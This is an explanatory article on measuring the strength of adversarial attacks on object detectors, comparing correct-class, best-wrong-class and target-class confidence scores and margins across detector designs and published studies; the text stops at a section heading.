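# Detection confidence as a measure of adversarial attack strength: the correct-class, best-wrong-class and target-class scores

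## How an object detector arrives at a confidence score

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that finds and names the objects in a picture. A detector takes an image and returns a list in which each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a label from a fixed vocabulary, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The vocabulary comes from the training data. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark collection of photographs, has 20 labels, and COCO, a larger and now standard one, has 80. Cars, robots and surveillance systems run detectors on live video, and their software usually works from the list alone.

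The confidence score determines which detections are kept and how they are ranked. Researchers who attack detectors to learn how they fail also use it to measure how much damage an attack did. How well it measures this depends on how the detector computes it, and detectors differ in this more than the shared name suggests.

### From image to list

In the Ultralytics code for the YOLO26 detector family, for example, the network processes a 640 by 640 pixel image on three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. It produces one candidate box per cell, 8,400 in all, and computes four coordinates and one score per label for each box. With COCO's 80 labels, that makes 672,000 scores per image, nearly all of them close to zero. The first YOLO, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), used only 98 boxes per image.

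A dog in the picture raises the scores of many neighbouring candidates. *Soft-NMS* (2017) points out that nothing in the network makes it output only one box per object. Every box on the dog after the first correct one would count as an error. Two clean-up steps deal with the extra boxes.

The first is the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, uses 0.25 as the default in its inference library. The user can change the threshold without retraining the model, and so partly controls how many detections remain in the final list.

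The next step is non-maximum suppression (NMS). As OpenMV's *Non-max suppression* describes it, NMS sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Roboflow's default threshold is an IoU of 0.45.

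Many pipelines run this procedure separately for each label. MMDetection, an open-source detection library, does this in *Source code for mmdet.core.post_processing.bbox_nms*, as does Roboflow's function unless the user chooses the "class-agnostic" variant. When labels are processed separately, a "dog" box is compared only with other "dog" boxes, so one animal can appear on the final list twice, as a dog at 0.7 and a cat at 0.6. The class-agnostic variant deletes the cat box, although the network's output is the same in both cases.

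Some detectors do not use NMS. DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), is trained to assign one prediction to each real object and label the rest "no object". YOLO26 has two heads, each a set of final layers that turns image features into boxes and scores. One head is dense and needs NMS. The other is trained to give a single box per object and returns at most 300 detections. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls the NMS-free head the default, but the current Ultralytics documentation makes the dense head the default because it gains 0.6 to 0.8 points of accuracy on COCO. The two heads compute their scores with separate layers, so one set of weights can give two different confidences for the same object in the same photograph. If an attack study names only "YOLO26", readers cannot tell which score it measured.

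### Three ways to form the score

Older YOLO models multiply two estimates. The network gives each box an objectness value, a measure of whether it contains any object at all, and separately estimates the probability of each label on the assumption that some object is there. Redmon and colleagues wrote the product as

$$\text{score}_i = \Pr(\text{label}_i \mid \text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

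The IoU in this formula is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The detector cannot measure this overlap at run time because the true box is unknown. Training pushes the objectness output towards the overlap, so the network gives a single estimate of both whether an object is present and how well the box fits it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the score in this form.

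A box with objectness 0.9 and a dog probability of 0.8 has a dog score of 0.72. If an attack lowers objectness to 0.2 without changing the label probabilities, the dog score drops to 0.16, and the scores of all other labels on that box fall in the same proportion.

Two-stage detectors took another route. They first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) classified with a softmax over the object labels plus one catch-all label, "background", and its successor Faster R-CNN kept that arrangement. A softmax turns the network's raw outputs $z$ into shares that sum to 1:

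$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

DETR uses the same construction with "no object" in place of background. *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes DETR's predictions as slots for the model to fill, with "no object" as the correct answer for every empty slot. Neither design uses a separate objectness value in the final score. Faster R-CNN computes objectness at the earlier stage, to rank the proposed regions and remove those that overlap a higher-ranked one too closely (*Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives an IoU of 0.7 as the typical limit). Regions removed at that stage never receive a label score.

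The third construction gives each label its own yes-or-no estimate. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, kept objectness but replaced the softmax with independent logistic classifiers, on the ground that labels in some datasets overlap: a box can correctly be both "Woman" and "Person". Many recent one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and labels in one pass, have since dropped objectness as well. In the Ultralytics head each label's raw output goes through its own sigmoid,

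$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

and the output array for YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26 has room for four coordinates and the label scores, nothing more. These models have no background label. Empty ground shows up as a box on which every label scores low. The open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, which accepts labels as text prompts, ends in the same sigmoid.

Softmax and independent sigmoids can respond very differently to the same change in raw outputs. Suppose the raw outputs for one box are 3 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for background, and ignore all other labels. Softmax gives dog and cat 0.49 each. Independent sigmoids, which don't use the background value, give them 0.95 each. If an attack raises the cat output from 3 to 5 without changing the dog output, the dog score falls to 0.12 under softmax, because softmax scores must sum to 1. Under sigmoids, the dog score stays at 0.95 and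 the cat score rises to 0.99. Measured by the dog score alone, the attack would look strong on the softmax detector and appear to have no effect on the sigmoid detector.

Two labels can both score high on the same box only if each has its own sigmoid, as in the recent YOLO models and in YOLOv3, where objectness must also be high. Softmax scores sum to 1, so two of them cannot both exceed one half, and multiplying by objectness does not raise that limit. Even the NMS-free head in YOLO26 can return one box with two labels, because its code ranks pairs of box and label.

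### When a detection counts as correct

Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its detections with boxes that people drew by hand. A detection is a true positive if its label is right, its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box reaches a set threshold, and no higher-scoring detection has already been matched to that box. Otherwise it is a false positive. Suppose two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels, and one is 25 pixels to the right of the other. They share 7,500 square pixels and together cover 12,500, so their IoU is 0.6. That is enough at the traditional threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

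Average precision (AP) sums up a detector's performance on one label. Suppose the test images contain two dogs and the detector reports three.

| Dog detection | Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Precision is the share of reported dogs that are real, and recall is the share of real dogs that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 2/3 over the second half, so AP is about 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all labels.

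The scores affect AP only through their order. If an attack halved all three, to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, AP would remain 0.83. If it lowered only the first, from 0.90 to 0.65, the false alarm would rank first and AP would fall to 0.67 (using the common convention that assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one). Redmon and Farhadi criticized this dependence on rank, which lets two detectors of very different practical quality both get a perfect score.

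AP scores depend on the convention used. COCO uses AP for the average over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95, and YOLOv3 scored 33.0 on that measure but 57.9 at a level of 0.5 alone. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses AP for the average over labels at one IoU level and mAP for the average over several levels. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) cautions that home-made versions of the metric can disagree with the official COCO tool even under the same name.

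### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image, or a scene in front of a camera, that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. In the commonest form the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to every pixel of an image $x$ and looks for the change that makes the detector's error, its loss $\mathcal{L}$ against the true answer $y$, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

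The constraint limits how much any single pixel may change, and people do not notice the difference when $\epsilon$ is small. An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image, but the pixels there may change by any amount. Attackers have also put patterns on the object itself, such as on a T-shirt, so that the attack still works as the wearer moves. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common precautions for printed attacks: optimising over simulated changes of light and viewing angle, and favouring colours that a printer can reproduce.

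The attacker's knowledge of the detector matters as much as the form of the attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute which pixel changes degrade its detections most. Without the weights, an attacker can send the detector queries and study its outputs, or build the attack on a different model and transfer it, which usually makes it weaker. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that recent whole-image attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors, the family descended from DETR.

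A successful attack can have several outcomes. In suppression, which much of the literature calls "vanishing", the detector no longer lists the object under any label. In mislabelling, it lists the object under a wrong label. Other attacks fill the list with invented objects, or move the box while leaving the label and score intact. A moved box can keep a confidence of 0.9 while its IoU with the real object falls below 0.5, and an evaluator then records both a missed object and a false alarm. Winter and colleagues also list attacks that only slow the detector down, and untargeted attacks that cause a mixture of errors without aiming for a particular one.

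Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, produced most of these outcomes with one procedure, changing only which part of the loss it followed. Lowering objectness made objects vanish, and raising it filled the image with false ones. Attacking the classification part made a detector label stop signs as umbrellas, while the boxes stayed in place and a nearby person and car kept their labels. Chow and colleagues call all three attacks targeted because the attacker chose the outcome in each. In the narrower sense that matters for reading scores, only the umbrella attack is targeted, because the attacker chose the wrong label in advance.

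Winter and colleagues observe that an attack on an image classifier either changes the answer or fails to. Detection has no such simple test. Suppose a sigmoid-based detector with a confidence threshold of 0.25 and per-label NMS reports a stop sign at 0.92 on a clean image. One attack lowers that score to 0.30. Another lowers it only to 0.80 but raises "umbrella" from almost nothing to 0.85 on the same box. The detector still reports the stop sign in both cases, so the count of lost detections is zero for both attacks, though at a threshold of 0.35 it would be one for the first. The first attack is much stronger if strength is measured by the fall in the correct label's score, but the second is stronger if it is measured by the highest score of any wrong label, or by the score of "umbrella" if the attacker chose that label.

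## The three class scores and what each pattern shows

Which of two attacks on the same stop sign ranks as stronger can depend on which of three scores researchers use. Let $c$ be the true label of the attacked object and $t$ a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. The correct-class score $s_c$ is the confidence the detector gives to $c$. The best-wrong-class score $s_w$ is the highest confidence it gives to any label except $c$. The target-class score $s_t$ is the confidence it gives to $t$. An untargeted attack has no $t$, and so no $s_t$.

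A detector may put many boxes on one object, so the definitions need a rule for combining them. Write $B(x)$ for the boxes that belong to the object in image $x$, and $p_k(b)$ for the confidence score of label $k$ on box $b$. The object's score for a label is the highest that any of its boxes gives to that label:

$$s_k(x) = \max_{b \in B(x)} p_k(b), \qquad s_w(x) = \max_{k \neq c} s_k(x)$$

The margin is the correct-class score minus the best-wrong-class score, $s_c - s_w$. It is positive while the correct class scores higher and negative once a wrong class does.

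We can also measure how much each score changes from the clean image $x$ to its attacked version $x'$. The change in the correct-class score is $\Delta s_c = s_c(x') - s_c(x)$, and $\Delta s_w$ and $\Delta s_t$ are defined the same way. $\Delta s_c$ is negative when the correct-class score drops.

The chosen label is one of the wrong labels, so $s_t$ cannot exceed $s_w$, and the two are equal exactly when the chosen label is the leading wrong one. However, $s_t$ can rise by more than $s_w$ during an attack. Suppose that on the clean image the leading wrong label, "parking meter", scores 0.03 and the chosen label, "umbrella", scores 0.01, and the attack then raises "umbrella" to 0.71. The target-class score rises by 0.70 but the best-wrong-class score rises by only 0.68, because $s_w$ starts at the score for "parking meter" and ends at the score for "umbrella".

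Background and "no object" do not count as wrong labels here because no detector reports a box as background, although softmax detectors assign them a share of the probability. Suppose an attack on a softmax detector leaves "stop sign" at 0.18, the best wrong label at 0.05 and background at 0.70. With background excluded, $s_w$ is 0.05, and the scores correctly show that the object is no longer detected. With background included, $s_w$ would be 0.70, and the object would look mislabelled. This error would be common, because many vanishing attacks lower the object's class score and raise the background score, as Nguyen and colleagues describe.

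### Reading the scores from a detector

The researcher first finds the boxes that belong to the object, commonly those with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the hand-drawn box. This search must be repeated on the attacked image, because an attack can change which boxes the detector proposes. When Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) attacked Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, the network proposed new regions on the altered image and could still classify some of them correctly. They therefore attacked many more regions at once. They raised the overlap limit in the proposal stage from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of regions from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, so that most plausible boxes lay only a few pixels from an attacked one. They used a loose rule to match regions to objects, requiring only an IoU above 0.1 and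 a confidence above 0.1 for the true label.

The class scores can be taken before or after NMS. Before NMS, every candidate box has all three scores. After NMS, only the surviving pairs of box and label remain. If the software keeps only the top label for each box, the wrong labels are lost whenever the correct class scores highest. A confidence threshold of 0.25 removes a correct-class score of 0.18, so the researcher needs a rule for what to record when no box is found. Class-agnostic NMS can also delete the box with the highest wrong-class score. Scores from before NMS show more of the attack's effect on the network, while scores from after NMS match what a car or camera system would receive.

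The next step is to take the maximum score over boxes, rather than the average, because of how NMS works. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes usually overlap an object. If an attack fools only one, NMS selects another, so the attack has to fool all of them at once to erase the object. The average could fall a long way while one box still scored 0.9 and kept the object detected.

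The same choice arises in the design of attacks. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for optimising and testing attacks in simulated street scenes. When it attacks DETR or YOLOv11, it computes the loss only on the candidate that scores highest for the relevant label. Wu and colleagues instead sum a penalty over all candidates with a raw score above −1. A positive score means that an object is present, so with this cutoff the optimiser doesn't keep lowering the scores of boxes that are already far below detection.

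Taking the maximum separately for each label can combine scores from different boxes. Suppose one box gives "stop sign" 0.80 and "umbrella" 0.10, and an overlapping box gives them 0.30 and 0.75. The object then has $s_c = 0.80$ and $s_w = 0.75$, a margin of 0.05, while the margins within the two boxes are 0.70 and −0.45. A study that computes the margin inside each box will report different numbers from one that computes it for the whole object.

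For video, the researcher computes the three scores in every frame and then averages each one. The average can be far from the score in any single frame. For example, a correct-class score of 0.9 in half the frames and 0.1 in the rest averages 0.5. Averaging also affects $s_w$ and $s_t$ differently, because the leading wrong label can change from frame to frame while the target label stays fixed. For example, if "umbrella" scores 0.7 and then 0.1 in two frames, while "kite" scores 0.1 and then 0.7, the average of $s_w$ is 0.7, but each label averages only 0.4. A high average $s_w$ can therefore come from a detector that switches between several wrong labels.

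### Six readings of one stop sign

The table gives invented scores for a stop sign that an attacker wants the detector to classify as an umbrella. The confidence threshold is 0.5, and NMS runs separately for each label.

| State | $s_c$ | $s_w$ | $s_t$ | Margin | What the detector lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.89 | Stop sign |
| Suppressed | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.13 | Nothing |
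| Mislabelled | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.02 | −0.43 | Some wrong label, but not umbrella |
| Steered to the chosen label | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.59 | Umbrella |
| Weakened but still detected | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 | Stop sign |
| Two labels at once | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.04 | Stop sign and umbrella |

The correct-class score is nearly the same in the suppressed and mislabelled rows, at 0.18 and 0.21, so it doesn't distinguish the two attacks by itself. The best-wrong-class score is 0.05 in the suppressed row, where the detector no longer lists the sign, and 0.64 in the mislabelled row, where it lists the sign under the wrong class. The difference could matter a good deal for a car, which might brake for an unexpected object but has nothing to react to if the list is empty.

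In the mislabelled row, the target-class score shows that the attacker did not get the intended result. The attack replaced the stop sign in the list with something else, perhaps a parking meter, while "umbrella" rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. This would count as a success in an untargeted test but a failure in a targeted one. In the steered row, $s_t$ equals $s_w$, so "umbrella" is the leading wrong label, and its score of 0.71 is also above the threshold. If both scores were 0.06, "umbrella" would still be the leading wrong label, but the detector would not list it.

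In the weakened row, the attack cut the correct-class score from 0.92 to 0.55 and raised a wrong-class score from 0.03 to 0.40. It would still look like a complete failure in a count of lost detections. A slightly stronger version of the same attack could push the correct-class score below the threshold.

When the detector reports both the correct label and a wrong one, the correct-class score has fallen by only 0.11, and most of the attack's effect is on the wrong label's score. A single box can have both scores this high only if the detector uses independent sigmoids. A softmax detector can still produce the same three scores from two overlapping boxes, one with "stop sign" at 0.81 and one with "umbrella" at 0.77, because per-label NMS keeps both.

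One attack can produce several of these patterns in turn. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) shows an image on which the attack first made the detector report wrong objects. By the 90th iteration, the detector reported no objects at a threshold of 0.50. At a threshold of 0.25 it still reported objects, but inaccurately from the 75th iteration on. On a second image, in which the box of an orange lay inside the box of a person, the attack took about 580 iterations to remove every detection at the 0.50 threshold. Whether a study records mislabelling or suppression can therefore depend on when the attack stops.

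### What the margin cannot show

The suppressed and weakened stop signs have almost the same margin, 0.13 and 0.15, but only the weakened one is still on the list. The margin is the true label's score minus the best wrong label's score, so it can be the same whether both scores are high or low. The confidence threshold, however, applies to each score separately.

The margin determines the outcome when it is at least the threshold $\tau$ or at most $-\tau$. Because scores cannot be negative, a margin of at least $\tau$ means that $s_c$ is at least $\tau$, and the detector still reports the true label. A margin of $-\tau$ or lower means that $s_w$ is at least $\tau$, and the detector reports a wrong label. Between those limits, the same margin can come with different outcomes. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, the mislabelled stop sign has a margin of −0.43, but so does an object with $s_c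 = 0.02$ and $s_w = 0.45$, for which the detector would list nothing. An object is suppressed when $s_c$ and $s_w$ are both below $\tau$, so checking for suppression requires both scores.

In detectors with a separate objectness value, the margin can also shrink without any change in the label probabilities, because lower objectness scales down all the label scores on a box together. If objectness falls to a fifth of its clean value, the clean stop sign's scores go from (0.92, 0.03, 0.01) to about (0.18, 0.006, 0.002), and its margin falls from 0.89 to 0.18. The ratio of $s_c$ to $s_w$ stays the same, so checking it gives a rough way to tell how a suppression came about. In the suppressed row of the table, the ratio fell from about 31 to under 4 and the best wrong label rose from 0.03 to 0.05. Lower objectness alone could not have caused this, so the attack must also have changed the label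 probabilities. The test only works within a single box, and the maximum may move to a different box after the attack.

Low objectness can also hide a wrong label that has a high probability. A box with an umbrella probability of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.2 has an umbrella score of only 0.18. The best-wrong-class score correctly measures what the detector will report, but it understates how far the attack has moved the classification. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to record objectness and the label probabilities as well as their product.

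The meaning of "objectness" needs checking, because Wu and colleagues use the word for two different scores. In a two-stage detector, the objectness score ranks general objects, but in a one-stage detector, it is the strength of the "person" label. Their patches for one-stage detectors therefore lower a correct-class score, even though it is called objectness.

### Where the margin comes from

The margin entered this field as a quantity for attackers to optimise, in work on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier choose a given wrong label. Their method minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the following loss:

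$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit, or raw network output, for label $i$. The inner maximum is taken over every label except the chosen one, so it includes the true label. At the start, the true label normally has the highest logit, and the loss is that logit minus the chosen label's. Once the chosen label has the highest logit, the difference is negative.

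The confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) determines how far the attack continues past that point. The loss keeps falling until the chosen label's logit leads by $\kappa$, so $\kappa = 0$ requires only a tie. If only two labels matter, a tie gives the chosen label a softmax score of 0.50, and a lead of 3 ($\kappa = 3$) gives it about 0.95. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes $\kappa$ as the minimum confidence margin the attacker wants, and warns that examples made with $\kappa = 0$ are fragile because any slight change to the image may restore the original label. Carlini and Wagner used 0 in their main attacks and proposed higher-confidence examples for testing whether an attack carries over from one model to another. The margin was therefore already used to measure attack strength, in addition to whether the label changed.

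Carlini and Wagner considered only attacks with a chosen label. The version for attacks without one is in code libraries built on their work. *Torchattacks* (2020) gives it as

$$g(x') = \max\Big(Z_c(x') - \max_{i \neq c} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, computed from logits instead of confidence scores. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) adds $\kappa$ to the difference and sets the floor at zero. The two formulas differ only by the constant $\kappa$, so the optimiser finds the same images with either one.

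Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions in their attack on images of handwritten digits, and the choice between logits and softmax scores made a large difference. When they computed the gap between the target label and its best rival on softmax scores, one version of the attack succeeded in 44% of cases with a randomly chosen wrong label and 18% with the hardest wrong label. When they computed the same gap on logits, the attack succeeded every time. They attributed the weakness of other softmax-based losses to gradients that are tiny around the clean image and then grow exponentially, so no single weighting suits the whole search.

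Logits and scores also give different margins when used for measurement. Under independent sigmoids, scores of 0.99 and 0.95 have a margin of 0.04, and so do scores of 0.52 and 0.48. The corresponding logit margins are 1.65 and 0.16, a tenfold difference. The suppressed and weakened stop signs also have different logit margins, but the suppressed sign, which the detector no longer reports, has the larger one and so appears safer. If the scores come from sigmoids, its logit margin is 1.43 and the weakened sign's is 0.61. Under softmax, the figures are 1.28 and 0.32.

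That result follows from what the margin was designed to measure. A classifier always outputs a label, so it can be wrong only by scoring another label above the correct one, and the margin measures how close it is to doing so. A detector can also be wrong by detecting nothing, which a margin between two labels doesn't measure.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues carried the idea over to detectors in an attack they named Dense Adversary Generation. It treats every proposed region as a small classification problem. Each region $b_n$ has a true label $c_n$, and the attack assigns it a wrong label $t_n$. The loss adds up the gaps between the two raw outputs:

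$$L = \sum_{n} \big[ Z_{c_n}(b_n) - Z_{t_n}(b_n) \big]$$

Lowering $L$ reduces the true label's score and raises the assigned label's score in all regions at once. The assigned label comes from a random shuffle of the label list, redone for each image, so all the dogs in one photograph receive the same wrong label. The loss corresponds to $s_c - s_t$, which equals the margin only if the assigned label happens to be the highest-scoring wrong label.

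The stopping rule uses a different comparison. After each iteration, Xie and colleagues keep only the regions in which the true label still has the highest output. The attack ends when no regions remain, or after 150 iterations. An attack meant to make the detector label a dog as "train" can therefore stop because "sofa" has the highest output.

This mixture may explain why reviews classify the attack differently. Nguyen and colleagues list it as targeted, which fits the loss. *Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning* (2017) calls it non-targeted, which fits the stopping rule and the stated aim of making every prediction wrong. In a table of class scores, the attack could appear in the mislabelled row or the steered row, depending on the image.

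A targeted attack can also cause suppression. Xie and colleagues include background as the 21st label in their list for PASCAL VOC. Randomly reshuffling the labels so that none stays in place assigns background to a given object label about one time in 20. For those objects, an attack that reaches its assigned label removes the object from the detector's output.

Xie and colleagues' perturbation lowered the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.14 to 5.92 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while a randomly rearranged copy of the same perturbation left it at 68.68. This is good evidence that the perturbation's pattern caused the drop, rather than noise alone. But mAP falls both when the detector misses an object and when it mislabels one, so these figures cannot show how often the detector chose the assigned label.

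### A condition with a minimum in place of a maximum

Pham and colleagues also compare the true label with the wrong ones, but with a formula that behaves quite differently. They count a detector as fooled about an object when

$$\Pr(c \mid o) - \min_{j \neq c} \Pr(j \mid o) \le \mathcal{T}$$

where $\Pr(j \mid o)$ is the probability of label $j$ given that the box contains an object, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the confidence threshold. The formula subtracts the lowest wrong-label score, where the margin subtracts the highest. A detector with 80 labels gives nearly all of them scores close to zero, so the minimum is close to zero as well. What remains is roughly the condition that the true label's score is at or below the threshold.

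In the stop-sign readings, with a threshold of 0.5 and the minimum taken as zero, the suppressed, mislabelled and steered signs meet the condition and the other three do not. The condition is therefore met when the true label has left the list, regardless of what replaced it. This agrees with the explanation Pham and colleagues give in words, that the class confidence has to fall below the threshold.

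Replacing the minimum with a maximum would not fix the formula. Any margin of 0.5 or less would count as a success, so only the clean stop sign would not qualify. The weakened sign would count as a successful attack even though the detector still reports it correctly. A condition for mislabelling must require $s_w$ both to exceed $s_c$ and to reach the threshold. The maximum is correct in an earlier formula in the same paper, which describes a plain classifier and uses zero in place of the threshold. With a minimum there, the classifier would count as fooled only if the true label scored no higher than the least likely label.

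Pham and colleagues first define each label's score as its probability times objectness, but then drop objectness from the condition. This is harmless when comparing two labels on the same box, because the same factor multiplies both scores, but it matters when comparing a score with a fixed threshold. For example, a box with a stop-sign probability of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.3 has a score of 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 removes it. Without objectness, the value compared with the threshold is roughly 0.9, so the attack is not counted as a success. This problem does not arise with YOLOv8, which they use for most of their analysis, because it has no separate objectness output.

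None of this affects how their attack runs. The algorithm changes pixels inside the predicted boxes to increase the detector's whole training loss, which combines location, objectness and label errors. It stops when no boxes remain or when it reaches a set amount of distortion or a set success rate. The success rates in their comparison of detectors are proportional falls in mAP, so they don't measure how often a wrong label beat the right one. For example, images made to fool the largest YOLOv8 model reduced the mAP of a smaller one from 33.26 to 2.93, which the paper reports as a success rate of 91.19%.

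### What papers mean by "target class"

The target-class score takes its name from Carlini and Wagner, who use "target class" for the wrong label that the attacker wants. Other papers use "target" differently. Xie and colleagues use it for a region or pixel that the network has to classify. Nguyen and colleagues call the detector under attack the "target model", and describe the target of a vanishing attack as background, or the absence of any detection.

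The review *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018) prints the standard Carlini-Wagner loss but identifies $t$ as the true label. An attacker who followed that formula literally would raise the score of the correct class.

Phute and colleagues usually use "target class" to mean the true label of the attacked object. They report average precision for this class, which is lower for stronger attacks, and count an attack as successful when it suppresses the "target-class detection score". A reader who took this for the score of a label chosen by the attacker would interpret every result backwards, because a low score for a chosen label means that the attack has failed. If a stronger attack gives a lower number, the "target class" is almost certainly the true one.

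In one experiment, which has a target class in both senses, Phute and colleagues optimised a texture for a car against DETR. The main text describes the aim as targeted suppression, but the supplement describes an attack meant to make the detector report a suitcase. The true label is "car", and the chosen label would then be "suitcase". The table of results gives average precision only for the vehicle. A value of zero there could mean that DETR did not detect the car, reported it as a suitcase, or reported it as something else.

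## The case for measuring the fall in the correct-class score

An attacker who wants a detector to miss an object must lower the detector's confidence in it, so the fall in the correct-class score is an obvious measure of the attack's strength. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) take this view in *ARMOR*, a study of cars seen from above. Their main measure, Conf, is the detector's average confidence over all the real cars in the test images. They also report average precision (AP) where false alarms matter, and elsewhere rely on Conf because it "directly measures attack success".

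ARMOR retrains a detector to resist adversarial patches on car roofs. Wang and colleagues black out everything outside the hand-drawn boxes around the cars and put a patch of random noise on each car. In the last phase they mix the original images back in, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat every region that isn't black as a car. They tested the method on YOLOv3 with 780 training images and 63 test images from a camera above a side street. The transfer patch in the table was made against the original detector, and the defence-aware patches against the retrained ones. They also printed the transfer patch and stuck it on the roof of a real car.

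| Average confidence (Conf) | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | Printed transfer patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A low Conf can reveal a successful attack even when AP is high. Under the defence-aware patch, the detector with ordinary retraining had a Conf of 0.14 but an AP of 0.95. AP was high because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the cars still outranked nearly everything else in the images. But with an average score of 0.14, at most 28% of the cars can have scored 0.50 or more, so software with the usual threshold of 0.50 would have discarded most of them.

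The opposite error occurred when Wang and colleagues left out the last phase of retraining. Conf under the defence-aware patch was 0.59, close to the full method's 0.62, but AP was only 0.30 because the detector reported many cars that did not exist. Conf averages over real cars only, so these false alarms could not affect it. Including the last phase raised AP to 0.97.

A low Conf also doesn't prove that an attack worked. Wang and colleagues tried the transfer patch on YOLO11 nano, a much smaller detector. Before retraining, the detector's average confidence was 0.13 with the patch and 0.12 without it, because it was poor at finding these cars even without the patch. To measure the attack, the researcher has to compare the attacked score with the clean one.

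### Three ratios

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already built that comparison into three measures in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They wanted to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector and found the existing measures hard to interpret for this purpose because, in their account, AP measures classification accuracy and attack success rate concerns misclassification. They measured the effect on objectness instead.

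The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is for digital tests, in which the researcher pastes the patch into an existing image and so has the same scene with and without it. Let $s_{j\ell}$ be the objectness of car $\ell$ in clean image $j$, and $\tilde{s}_{j\ell}$ its objectness with the patch. With $N$ images and $E_j$ detected cars in image $j$,

$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{E_j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{E_j}\frac{s_{j\ell}-\tilde{s}_{j\ell}}{s_{j\ell}}$$

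Higher values mean a stronger attack. (The original formula puts $E_j$ outside both sums, where $j$ is undefined. The version here averages within each image first.) The formula includes only cars that scored at least 0.5 on the clean image, so it never divides by a tiny number. On the patched image, Du and colleagues lowered the threshold almost to zero, so they had a score even for cars that a working system would no longer report.

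Outdoors nobody can film exactly the same frame with and without a printed patch. Du and colleagues therefore compared averages over two separate sets of frames, $m$ frames with the patch and $n$ frames without it. The objectness score ratio (OSR) for one car is

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{(\tilde{s}_1 + \dots + \tilde{s}_m)/m}{(s_1 + \dots + s_n)/n}$$

An OSR of 0.25 means that the car kept a quarter of its average score. The normalised detection rate (NDR) replaces each score with a yes-or-no test against a threshold $\tau$:

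$$\text{NDR}_\tau = \frac{\text{share of patched frames with } \tilde{s} \ge \tau}{\text{share of clean frames with } s \ge \tau}$$

NDR compares how often the detector finds the car with and without the patch. Lower values of both OSR and NDR mean a stronger attack.

AORR averages the reduction in each frame, while OSR divides the average score with the patch by the average score without it, so the two can differ on the same data. Suppose a car scores 0.9 in one frame and 0.5 in another, and a patch lowers both scores to 0.45. The individual reductions are 50% and 10%, so AORR is 30%. The average score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, so OSR is 0.64, a reduction of 36%.

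### Partial effects and the number of trials

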